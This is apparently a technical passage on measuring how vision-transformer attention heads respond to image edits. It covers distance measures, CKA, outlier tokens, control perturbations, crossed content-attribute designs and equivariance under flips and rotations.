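Let $a$ be a head's output on the original image and $b$ its output on the perturbed one. Two common measures of the shift are cosine distance and relative Euclidean distance:

$$d_{\cos}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{rel}}(a,b) = \frac{\lVert b-a\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

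Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. Relative distance also depends on their lengths, so the same value can come from a change in length or a rotation. It also becomes very large when $a$ is close to zero, which happens when the head was attending to a near-zero sink.

Cosine distance and relative distance can rank heads differently by how far they moved. Suppose head A's output goes from (3, 4) to (6, 8). Its direction stays the same, so the cosine distance is 0, but the relative distance is 5/5 = 1. Head B's output goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Its cosine distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, and its relative distance is √2/5, or about 0.28. Head B therefore moved more by cosine distance, and head A by relative distance.

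Cosine distance ignores length, which is risky when measuring a single head. The next layer normalises the whole residual stream, not each head's part separately, so a head that doubles its output makes up a larger share of the input to later layers. Cosine distance is more natural for CLIP's final embedding, because CLIP compares embeddings by cosine similarity.

Attention patterns need a different measure, since each row is a set of positive weights that sum to one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two such rows, $p$ and $q$, with their average $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

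$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

The measure is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that have no attended tokens in common. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it stays finite when a weight falls to zero. It ignores the layout of the image, so moving all the weight to the neighbouring patch gives the same score as moving it to the opposite corner. It also ignores the value vectors. The CLS row shows what the image summary draws on, whereas an average over all 197 rows mostly describes attention between patches.

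### Comparing sets of images with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works on a whole set of images at once. Put the head's outputs for $n$ original images in the rows of a matrix $X$ and its outputs for the perturbed versions in the rows of $Y$, then subtract each column's mean. In the linear version that Kornblith and colleagues mostly use,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

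where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the images have the same pattern of similarities to one another before and after the edit. If the head put two dogs close together and a lorry far away, and still does, CKA remains high.

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to compare different networks, whose coordinates don't correspond, so it disregards rotations and overall scaling. A probe compares a head with itself, so the coordinates do correspond, and a rotation would change the input to later layers. CKA also subtracts the column means, so if removing colour adds exactly the same vector to the head's output for every image, CKA is 1, however long that vector is.

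CKA can also be far too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when two sets of outputs are identical except for one point $\hat{x}$, which moves further and further away in one of them. CKA approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions over which the outputs spread. With 1,000 images, an initially typical point and $D = 25$, the limit is about 0.005, even though 999 of the outputs haven't changed. A probe could easily produce such a point if the edit makes a head leave its sink in just one image.

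Davari and colleagues also cite earlier findings that CKA can fail to detect the removal of low-variance directions, even when a classifier needs them. A head that encodes hue in a low-variance direction could therefore lose that information with little effect on CKA. Conversely, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations.

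The stability of CKA depends on the number of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compares whole models, uses 10,000 images for linear CKA. A variant of CKA that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly more than linear CKA, even with 30,000 images.

CKA isn't a true distance either, because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Adding up dissimilarities over a series of increasingly strong edits can therefore give inconsistent results. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a related measure, the distance between the two centred similarity tables. This obeys the triangle inequality and detects a change of scale, but like CKA it doesn't detect a constant shift, because it uses the same centring.

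### A yardstick for each head

Raw shifts are hard to compare across heads, because some heads write much longer vectors than others. A useful yardstick is how far the head's output moves when one swaps the image for an unrelated one:

$$r_h = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x}\,\lVert f_h(T(x)) - f_h(x)\rVert}{\mathrm{mean}_{x\neq x'}\,\lVert f_h(x) - f_h(x')\rVert}$$

A value of 0.1 means that the edit moves the output a tenth as far as switching to a different image does. The earlier comparison of colour jitter in CLIP and DINOv2 applied the same idea to final embeddings.

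Suppose that, in the example above, head A's outputs on unrelated images are typically 10 apart and head B's are 2 apart:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Output before and after | (3, 4) → (6, 8) | (3, 4) → (4, 3) |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.04 |
| Relative distance | 1 | 0.28 |
| Length of the shift | 5 | 1.41 |
| Distance between unrelated images | 10 | 2 |
| Shift as a share of that distance | 0.5 | 0.71 |

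Head B now ranks first, although its shift is less than a third as long. The shift is large relative to what head B usually encodes, but that doesn't mean it matters more to the network. To estimate the effect on later layers, it makes more sense to divide the shift by the standard deviation of the residual stream at the same token, since that is roughly what the next normalisation does.

If a head produces nearly the same output for every image, dividing by its spread across unrelated images can turn a trivial shift into a large ratio. Fesser and colleagues found a similar pattern in sinks that write a shared vector. Replacing the sink's value with one from another image changed the final patch tokens much less than inserting an ordinary value did. It therefore makes sense to report the spread alongside the ratio and set aside heads whose spread is close to zero. The unrelated images should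 also come from the same collection as the edited ones, because the spread depends on the collection. For example, a head that responds to colour will have a small spread on grey X-rays and a large one on holiday photographs.

### Outlier tokens

A few patch tokens can dominate all these averages. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* found that around 2% of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. Because Euclidean distance squares the entries, those 2% account for about two thirds of the total squared length (0.02 × 100 = 2, against 0.98 for the others). A distance over all the tokens in the residual stream therefore mostly measures the outliers. If noise in the sky moves an outlier to a different patch, the whole image seems to have changed.

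A linear classifier given a single outlier token identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. It was much less accurate at predicting the token's position in the image (22.8% against 41.7%). An outlier token in the sky may therefore shift because the aeroplane changed. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) attributes such artefacts to "lazy aggregation", in which a ViT uses irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image.

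Layer normalisation rescales long tokens to a standard size before they enter a head, so they affect heads mainly by attracting attention. The attention they attract can hide a shift as well as exaggerate one. Suppose a sink takes 90% of a token's attention before and after an edit, while the other 10% moves from one patch to another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.1, but it rises to 1 if the sink is left out and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one. Both values are correct, and it helps to report them with the sink's share of the attention.

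Screening by vector length alone misses some sinks. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* shows that some patches in DINOv2-L attract a lot of attention without having unusually long vectors. It also finds unusually long vectors in small models such as OpenCLIP-B, an open reproduction of CLIP, but not in the original DINO or DINOv2-B. One therefore has to check both length and attention in each model, and exclude the same positions from the original and perturbed runs.

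Models trained with registers, the extra empty tokens described earlier, do not have these outliers among their patches. Fesser and colleagues found that the registers act as sinks of both kinds instead, so the attention pattern still contains large weights unrelated to any patch. The frequency of sinks also varies greatly from head to head. In DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never had one, so a correction averaged over a layer would suit neither kind of head.

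For models without registers, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes a fix that needs no retraining. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons seem to drive them. The researchers added an empty token, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it and set their activations at all other tokens to zero. The outliers moved to the new token and classification accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model evidently needs the outliers somewhere. Processing both images of a pair this way would keep the outliers in one place, but the probe would then describe the modified network.

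### The direction of a shift

Distances record how far a head's output moved but not which way. Two heads with the same average distance may behave very differently: one may add the same vector to every image that loses its colour, while the other moves in a new direction each time. The mean difference vector captures what the shifts have in common, and dividing its length by the average length of the shifts gives a consistency score:

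$$\bar\Delta_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_h(x_i), \qquad C_h = \frac{\lVert\bar\Delta_h\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\Delta_h(x_i)\rVert}$$

The score is 1 if all shifts point the same way and 0 if they cancel. Shifts of similar length in unrelated directions give a score of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ images, so 0.1 is unremarkable for 100 images but quite notable for 10,000. The score complements CKA because it is 1 for a constant shift, which CKA doesn't detect.

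A head can respond to an attribute even when the mean difference is zero. For example, a head might respond only to colour and encode redness along one axis. An edit that rotates the hue by half a circle turns a red car cyan, moving the output by (−5, 0), and a cyan car red, moving it by (5, 0). Over these two cars, the average length of the shifts is 5, but the mean difference vector is zero.

For some edits, such as flipping an image horizontally, the shifts can cancel by symmetry. Flipping an image twice restores it, so the shift from the mirror image to the original is exactly the opposite of the shift from the original to the mirror image. If a collection contains the mirror image of each of its pictures, the mean difference is zero for every head, however far flipping moves its representation of each picture. Collections of ordinary photographs come fairly close to this, because most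 scenes are about as likely to face left as right.

To detect opposite shifts along a common line, one can look for the direction $u$ that captures most of their squared length:

$$S_h = \max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\frac{\sum_i \left(u\cdot\Delta_h(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i\lVert\Delta_h(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

Squaring removes the sign, so the redness head scores 1 on this measure and 0 on consistency. We can then check whether the sign of each shift depends on the original colour. If both scores are low but the shifts are long, either the head's response depends on the image in a more complicated way, or the edit disturbs it with no common pattern.

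High consistency can also be misleading, because side effects can be as regular as the intended change. Rotating every photograph by 30 degrees puts black triangles in the same four corners, so the representation of a head that responds to black corners will shift in the same direction each time.

### Reconstructing the image

Feature inversion turns an internal representation back into a picture, so that one can see which properties of the image are still recoverable. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, applied it to a ViT-B/16 and to DETR, an object detector that passes an image through a convolutional network, a transformer encoder and a decoder. For each stage $j$ they trained an inverse network $g_j$ to recover that stage's input from its output, minimising the average squared error

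$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{j-1} - g_j(x_j)\rVert^2$$

Applying these inverse networks one after another, from a chosen stage back to the pixels, produces the picture.

To study colour, Rathjens and colleagues cut out objects using the outlines in the COCO dataset and recoloured them in six ways: setting the hue to red, green or blue, rotating it by 120 or 240 degrees, and removing the colour. They then measured how much the reconstructions of the six versions differed from one another. In the ViT, the difference stayed almost constant from input to encoder output, and the false colours remained visible. In DETR, the difference fell steadily up to the encoder. By the decoder, a stop sign that had been green in the input came out red, and a grey giraffe came out yellow. The difference rose again there, which they attribute to distorted shapes rather than returning colours.

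If the reconstruction shows a red stop sign, DETR may represent stop signs as red, or it may have discarded the colour, leaving the inverse network to fill in the most likely one from its training. Either way, this method can no longer recover the green. Consistent with this, recolouring images in a separate test did not affect DETR's detection performance but lowered the ViT's classification accuracy.

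The numerical comparison has the same problem of scale as the distances above. Inverse networks that minimise squared error tend to produce averaged, blurry pictures when information is missing, and these differ less from one another in every respect, including colour. DETR's reconstructions from the encoder had about five times the squared error of the ViT's. Dividing the measured difference by the difference between reconstructions of unrelated images would show whether colour in particular had faded.

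A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that can be recovered from it. A ViT's residual stream can carry the original colours through all 12 layers because no layer overwrites them. Rathjens and colleagues inverted whole stages, so their results don't show which heads respond to colour. One could train an inverse network on a single head's output, but that output has only 64 numbers for each 768-number patch, so the inverse network would probably have to fill in more of the picture itself.

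## Separating the perturbed attribute from image content

If converting photographs to greyscale shifts a head's output a long way, always in the same direction, the head may be responding to colour, to a side effect of the conversion, or to colour only in certain kinds of picture. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter has to compare the shift with those caused by other edits and check whether it holds across images with different content. Content here means everything in an image that the edit is meant to leave unchanged.

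### Same-image pairs

Because a probe compares each photograph with its own edited copy, differences between photographs, such as subject or sharpness, can't account for the shift. Pairing also makes the estimate of the average shift more precise. Suppose a head's output along some direction has a standard deviation of 5 across photographs, while the shift from greyscale conversion has a standard deviation of 1. With two unrelated groups of 100 images, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{25/100 + 25/100} \approx 0.71$. With 100 pairs it is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, which is small enough to clearly reveal an average shift of 0.5 that the unrelated groups would probably miss.

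The usefulness of a pair depends on the quality of its edit. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) paired images with copies that lacked one visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. They discarded pairs where the edit failed to remove the cue, substantially changed something else or left conspicuous artefacts. Their two main datasets had been made by pasting objects onto backgrounds, so Wang and Lu kept the object and replaced or removed the chosen component instead of retouching a finished photograph.

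They also kept only pairs where removing the cue lowered the classifier's score for its prediction by some minimum amount. This suited their aim of following an influential cue through the network. A study of how strongly a head responds should avoid selecting pairs by the size of that head's shift, because that would inflate the average shift.

Even if every image pair is edited perfectly, averaging over more pairs doesn't remove the edit's side effects, because they are present in every pair. The average can also hide that a head shifts strongly for some image content and not at all for other content.

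### Subtracting a control perturbation

A control perturbation addresses the side effects. It matches the target edit in its side effects but leaves the attribute unchanged, or changes it differently. Writing $T$ for the target edit and $K$ for the control, the difference-in-differences score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(f_h(T(x_i)) - f_h(x_i)\big) - \big(f_h(K(x_i)) - f_h(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

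If greyscale conversion moves a head's output by 4 along some direction and the control moves it by 3, the score is 1. The original image's output cancels, so the score is the average difference between the head's outputs for the two edited versions.

The cancellation works for vectors but not for distances. Suppose the target edit shifts the output by (3, 0) and the control shifts it by (0, 3). Both shifts have length 3, so subtracting the lengths gives zero, although the two edited outputs are about 4.2 apart. Subtracting the vectors before measuring the length is better. That length still includes any effect specific to the control, so the results should also report the two shifts separately.

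Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used a control of this kind to measure how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. The accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 on nine broad classes fell from 96.2% to 76.3%. Because cutting and pasting leaves artefacts, they also pasted the objects onto backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, and accuracy was 82.3%. Only 6.0 points of the original 19.9-point drop therefore reflect the change in what the background indicates about the class.

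The control probably also removes some genuine dependence on the background. A dog cut out of a beach scene may be pasted onto a sofa, which still suggests a dog but no longer fits the dog's pose or lighting. The 13.9 points therefore combine the effect of artefacts with the effect of losing a fitting scene. These accuracies are also for a whole convolutional network, so they show how much a control can change a conclusion but not how any attention head behaves.

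### Choosing a match

Choosing a control starts with the list of the target edit's side effects. Some plausible choices leave differences of their own:

| Target edit | Possible control | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to greyscale | Lower the brightness contrast by the same pixel displacement, keeping the colours | Only greyscale erases outlines between equally bright colours |
| Cover an object | Cover an equally large piece of background with the same fill | Objects tend to be more central and more detailed |
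| Paste in a background from another class | Paste in another background from the same class | The new scenes may differ in brightness or clutter |

Controls for photographs are rarely as close as Tartaglini and Lepori's rotated patch, which contains exactly the same pixels as the unrotated one.

A control can also be too similar to the target edit. Hue rotation keeps most outlines between colours, but using it as a control for greyscale conversion can hide a head's sensitivity to colour, because a head that encodes hue will respond to both edits. If greyscale moves the head's output by 4 and hue rotation moves it by 5 in the same direction, the score is −1, and the head appears insensitive to colour. Hue rotation is more useful for the narrower question of whether a head responds to the presence of colour or to particular hues.

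No single control matches everything, so it is better to use several with different faults. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, places cut-out objects on three neutral backgrounds: black, white, and noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones, roughly as in natural images. If a head shifts by a similar amount with all three, the brightness or flatness of the background is unlikely to be the reason.

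Subtraction also assumes that the attribute's effect and the side effects are additive. Attention weights often violate this assumption because they cannot exceed one. If the side effects alone raise a patch's weight to 0.95, colour can add at most 0.05, however sensitive the head is to it.

### Crossing contents with attributes

To find out whether a shift depends on the content, one can use a crossed design, in which every content appears with every value of the attribute. A simple model then splits the head's response into parts:

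$$h(c,a) = \mu + \alpha_c + \beta_a + \gamma_{ca} + \varepsilon$$

Here $h(c,a)$ is the head's output along a chosen direction for content $c$ and attribute value $a$, $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_c$ is the content effect, and $\beta_a$ is the attribute effect. The interaction $\gamma_{ca}$ is what a particular combination adds beyond those effects, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The network is deterministic, so the noise comes from differences among images of the same kind, such as one dog and another. With only one image per combination, we can't separate noise from interaction.

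In a balanced table, simple averages give the effects. Take an invented head P with these average outputs:

| Head P | Colour | Grey | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Car | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Dogs average 8 and cars 2, around an overall mean of 5, so the content effect is ±3. The column means are 7 and 3, so the colour effect is ±2. Adding both effects to the mean gives 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 for a colour dog, which matches the table exactly. The other three values also match, so content and colour do not interact. Removing the colour lowers the output by 4 for both dogs and cars.

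Now take head Q, which differs only in its response to the grey car:

| Head Q | Colour | Grey | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The content effect is now ±2 and the colour effect ±1. For the colour dog, adding these effects to the mean output gives 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, but the actual output is 10, so the interaction is +1. It is also +1 for the grey car and −1 for the other two combinations.

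"Colour head" is a reasonable working name for P, because removing the colour lowers its output by 4 in any mixture of dogs and cars. It is a poor name for Q, whose output drops by 4 for dogs and not at all for cars. Q's average drop of 2 describes neither group and depends on the choice of pictures. The average would be 3.6 in a collection with 90% dogs and 0.4 in one with 10% dogs.

If greyscale conversion changed a head's output more for dogs than for cars, there are several possible explanations. The head may respond to the colour of fur, or it may detect dogs and do so better when colour is available. Alternatively, most of the cars may have been silver, so the conversion hardly changed them. Comparing how much the pixel values changed in the dog and car images would test this last explanation.

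Some interactions disappear on a different scale. If an edit halves the output for every type of content, from 8 to 4 for dogs and from 4 to 2 for cars, the drops in output differ but the drops in its logarithm are equal. Q's interaction remains on any scale that preserves the order of the values, because the change from 10 to 6 is still a drop and the change from 4 to 4 is still zero.

### Content and attribute in a vector

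Real head outputs have many dimensions, so it also matters whether content and colour move the output in the same directions. P's outputs lie on a line, where the grey dog at 6 is closer to the colour car at 4 than to the colour dog at 10. A later layer reading that direction alone could easily confuse a difference in colour with a difference in content. Suppose another head encodes content on one axis and colour on a second, with effects the same size as P's. Relative to the mean, the grey dog is at (3, −2), the colour dog at (3, 2) and the colour car at (−3, 2). The grey dog is 4 from the colour dog and about 7.2 from the colour car, and a later layer can read either property separately.

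Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call this second arrangement factorization. They measure it as the share of the variance produced by one factor that lies outside the directions in which the other factors produce most of their variance. Factorization differs from invariance, where a factor produces little variance in any direction. In the example, both heads are equally far from invariant to colour, but only the head with two axes is factorized.

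The test set contained 100 scenes, with 10 versions of each scene for each of four factors: object pose, background, lighting and camera viewpoint. In the final layers of trained networks, factorization of all four was higher than in an untrained ResNet-50. Invariance typically increased for background and lighting but decreased for pose and viewpoint. A trained network can therefore respond more strongly to an object's pose while keeping that response separate from its responses to the other factors. Because each image changes only one factor, the test set can't show how two factors, such as pose and lighting, interact. The measurements were also made on layers rather than individual attention heads.

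For a fully crossed set of images, the model above extends directly to vectors. The share of the variation that the content and attribute effects explain is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c,a}\lVert h(c,a) - (\mu + \alpha_c + \beta_a)\rVert^2}{\sum_{c,a}\lVert h(c,a) - \mu\rVert^2}$$

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, used a version of this score on the final embeddings of CLIP, DINO and related models. Their image sets combine several properties, such as shape, size, position and colour. They estimated each effect by averaging the embeddings of all images that share a value, as in the tables, and rescaled the embeddings so that a few dominant directions wouldn't determine the score. Trained models scored 0.4 to 0.6, and a random baseline scored 0.12 to 0.42.

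An additive description therefore captures about half of what these embeddings contain. The rest includes any interactions, so an edit may not have the same effect on all image content. Uselis and colleagues also found that directions for the same property had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, compared with about 0.1 for different properties. This suggests that the final embedding is partially factorized, though individual heads may be quite different.

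$R^2$ can still be high when there is an important interaction. Of head Q's total variation of 24, the content effect accounts for 16, the colour effect for 4 and the interaction for 4. This gives an $R^2$ of 0.83, even though the interaction is as large as the colour effect. A claim about colour needs a comparison between those two.

### A grid of objects and painting styles

In real paintings, style and subject tend to go together. The University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing* separates them with a million images, made by redrawing each of 1,000 photographs in the style of each of 1,000 paintings. The photographs come from the THINGS collection of everyday objects, and the paintings come from ArtBench. A style-transfer network computes features for the photograph and the painting, gives the photograph's features the same averages and standard deviations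 as the painting's, and turns the result back into a picture.

The researchers recorded the CLS token after each layer of five kinds of ViT-B/16, including CLIP, DINOv3 and MAE, and searched for the most similar token from another image. In late layers, this nearest neighbour had the same style less than 1% of the time. After a learned linear map to 256 dimensions, it had the same style about 88% of the time. The late CLS token evidently contains much information about style, but other differences between images dominate the raw distances. Similarly, a style change might move a head's output only slightly compared with a change of object and still be clearly detectable.

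The learned style map still carried some content. The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* reports that when the map retrieved an image in the wrong style, the image more often showed the same kind of object if the map was larger or trained on a deeper layer. *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* likewise finds that vision encoders preserve style while strengthening content.

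All these results are for layers, but the grid would also suit a study of heads. The CLS outputs of all 144 heads in a ViT-B come to 9,216 numbers per image before projection, so a subset of 100 objects in 100 styles would require storing only about 92 million numbers. These would be enough to compute the content effect, style effect and interaction for each head. The style effect would still combine colour, texture and contrast, because the transfer network changes them together. The network also introduces artefacts throughout the grid, so comparisons within the grid are safer than comparisons with the original photographs.

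### COVAR's separate variations

The COVAR dataset varies more familiar properties. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, selected 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to place each object in 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. They then made 11 variants of each of these 33,000 images, bringing the total to 396,000. The variants are four changes of scale, two new viewpoints, two flips, a translation, a crop and a rotation.

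The dataset crosses background with each of the other properties, so one can check whether a change of scale has the same effect on a beach as in a kitchen. It doesn't cross the other properties with one another. No image combines a new viewpoint with a rotation, for example, so the dataset can't show how those two interact.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the accuracy of 18 CLIP variants and related models. They also estimated how many errors were due to the background, using the image regions that most affected each prediction. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the results include:

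| Images | Accuracy | Share of errors due to background |
|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New background and rotation | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background and scale | 25.0% | 33.9% |

Changing the viewpoint reduces accuracy about as much as changing the scale, but only the change of scale makes background errors more common. This is partly because the scale edit shrinks the object and fills the rest of the frame with new scenery. For the viewpoint images, a generator redraws the object and may distort it. A good control would be to have the same generator redraw the object from its original viewpoint.

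The effect of changing the background also depended strongly on image content. Accuracy for this model fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs, but it fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, and by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Some of the difference may come from the generator, which could easily damage a small animal more than an aeroplane. These accuracies are for whole models, so they don't identify which heads respond to background, scale or viewpoint.

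### When the edit changes the content

So far, content has meant whatever the experimenter intends to hold fixed. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, define it by what an augmentation actually leaves fixed. In their theory of training, a process $g$ generates an image from content $c$ and style $s$, and augmentation changes only the style:

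$$x = g(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = g(c, \tilde{s})$$

Under certain assumptions, training a network to give $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ similar representations, while keeping the representations spread out, provably recovers the content and discards the style. What counts as content depends on the augmentation, so hue is style if the edits change it but content if they only rotate the picture.

They tested this with computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, for which they knew every property. The representation predicted the background's hue almost perfectly after training with rotations ($R^2$ of 0.99), but hardly at all after training with colour distortion (0.01). The edits also had unintended effects. Rotating the whole image changed the object's position as well as its orientation, which the next section discusses. Colour distortion leaves an object's shape intact, but after training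 with it alone, a classifier using the representation identified the object only 42% of the time. When the researchers instead changed the hues in the program that generated the images, the classifier was always right. They suggest that the distortion introduced colour variation that the dataset didn't contain, which the network could use as a shortcut.

This definition is useful for a probe because it makes the experimenter state what an edit leaves unchanged. It fails when the attribute helps identify the object. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the example of distinguishing red cars from yellow ones. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that random colour changes in training help with most ImageNet categories but harm the representation of flowers. *Feature Dropout* (2022) mentions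 bird species and an extreme case in which repeated augmentation turns pictures of different classes into the same blank image.

After greyscale conversion, a lemon may be hard to tell from a lime. If a head's behaviour then shifts, it may be responding to the fruit's changed identity rather than to colour itself. In a crossed design, this could appear as an interaction, with a large shift for lemons and a small one for mugs. It makes sense to analyse such objects separately and to check whether people, or at least the model's own classifier, can still recognise them after the edit.

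Attribute and content may also be correlated in the image collection. In a simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained a representation to retain only content. It predicted style with an $R^2$ of 0.07 when all the variables were independent, and 0.80 when style depended on content and the variables within each group were correlated. Successfully predicting an attribute from a head is therefore weak evidence that the head encodes it, if the head could be encoding a correlated object instead. Crossing attributes with content removes that correlation from the test images, but not from the images on which the model was trained.

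### Testing a direction on new contents

The mean shift is often used as a direction that stands for the attribute. Whether it does so in general depends on how well it works for contents that played no part in estimating it. Suppose there are ten photographs each of 100 kinds of object. One can estimate the direction from 80 kinds and use the other 20 for testing:

$$s(x) = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{train}}\cdot\Delta_h(x)}{\lVert\bar\Delta_{\text{train}}\rVert}$$

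Here $\bar\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the mean shift over the 80 kinds, and the score $s(x)$ measures how far the shift for a new image goes in that direction. Splitting the images at random would be much less informative, because almost every test image of a spaniel would have other spaniels in the training group. With head Q, a random split of dogs and cars gives a positive average score, but estimating the direction from dogs and testing it on cars gives an average of zero, which correctly shows that the effect doesn't carry over.

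The two crossed studies tested different kinds of generalization. The Toronto researchers held out either two of the ten photographs of each object category or 20% of the styles, so every object category in the test also appeared in training. Uselis and colleagues held out combinations, which tests whether a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles can classify a red circle. Models with a higher additive score did better on this test. Neither split tests whether a direction works for a new kind of object.

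Photographs of the same object aren't independent evidence either, so the 200 test images above count as 20 contents. One can average the scores for each content and count how many averages are positive. If positive and negative were equally likely, 15 or more of the 20 averages would be positive about 2% of the time.

Holding out contents doesn't remove the side effects of an edit, such as the black corners that rotation leaves in every picture. The control perturbation therefore needs the same test, using its shifts projected onto the same direction. If the control scores as highly as the target edit on the held-out contents, the direction probably represents a side effect rather than the attribute.

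## Flips, rotations and translations: separating position from content

A colour edit leaves every object in place, so a probe can compare each token with the token at the same position in the original image. A flip, rotation or translation moves the objects to other tokens. If a head attends to a bird on the left of a photograph, its attention pattern will change after a left-right flip whether it stops attending to the bird or attends to it on the other side. To distinguish these cases, we need to compare the two runs both at the same grid positions and after undoing the movement.

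### A flip on a 14 by 14 grid

If the columns are numbered from 1 to 14, a left-right flip moves the contents of column $c$ to column $15-c$ in the same row. Consider a head that always attends to the patch directly to the left. Column 4 attends to column 3 both before and after the flip, even though its contents have changed, so the head's two attention patterns match at the same grid positions.

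Undoing the flip gives an attention pattern that doesn't match the original. The original contents of column 4 are now in column 11, which attends to column 10, and column 10 holds what was in column 5. In the original photograph's coordinates, column 4 therefore attends to its right neighbour instead of its left one.

A head that follows an object does the reverse. Suppose every patch attends to a bird in column 3. After the flip, the bird is in column 12 and the patches attend there instead, so the attention patterns before and after the flip don't match at the same grid positions. Undoing the flip moves column 12 back to 15 − 12 = 3, and the patterns match.

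The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence for four idealised heads that each put all their weight on one patch. It also includes a roll, which shifts the image a few columns to the right and wraps whatever leaves the frame around to the left. The values don't account for patches at the edges.

| Head attends to | Flip, same positions | Flip, realigned | Roll, same positions | Roll, realigned |
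|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-left corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flip alone can't distinguish the left-neighbour head from the corner head. The roll can, because a patch's left neighbour moves with it while the corner of the frame stays fixed. The head in which each patch attends to itself scores zero throughout, so these tests don't show whether it relies on position or content. A flip also can't separate the two for a bird in the exact centre of the picture, so test images should have off-centre objects.

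A head can also fail both comparisons. For example, a head that attends to birds only in the left half of the frame responds to a combination of position and content, like the interactions in the crossed design.

### Equivariance error

Let $\Pi_T$ be the matrix that moves each patch token to its new place under the transformation $T$ and leaves the CLS token where it is. A head's equivariance error is the distance between its response to the transformed image and the transformed response to the original:

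$$E_h(x,T) = \lVert O_h(T(x)) - \Pi_T\, O_h(x)\rVert$$

For attention patterns, both the rows and the columns have to move, so $A_h(T(x))$ is compared with $\Pi_T A_h(x)\Pi_T^\top$. Moving only the rows would make the bird-following head appear to fail. Any of the distances described earlier can replace the norm.

*REViT-v2* (2026) applies the same definition, with summed absolute differences, to a network designed to be equivariant. The test uses random weights, so the result reflects the architecture, not what the network learned. With rotations in steps of 45 degrees, errors appear from the first layer, probably because of interpolation. *Harmformer* (2024) notes that rotating an image amounts to rearranging its patches only if interpolation errors and edge effects are small.

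### Where the error comes from

A head on its own doesn't cause any equivariance error, as a short proof in *When Geometry Aligns* shows. Suppose someone rearranges the tokens entering a head, so that the queries, keys and values become $\Pi Q$, $\Pi K$ and $\Pi V$. The scores become $\Pi QK^\top\Pi^\top$. The softmax works row by row, so the weights become $\Pi A\Pi^\top$, and the output is

$$\Pi A\,\Pi^\top\Pi V = \Pi AV$$

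Reordering the input tokens of self-attention reorders its outputs in the same way. Layer normalisation and the MLP process each token separately, so the same holds for a whole layer. Any equivariance error must therefore come from differences in the tokens themselves.

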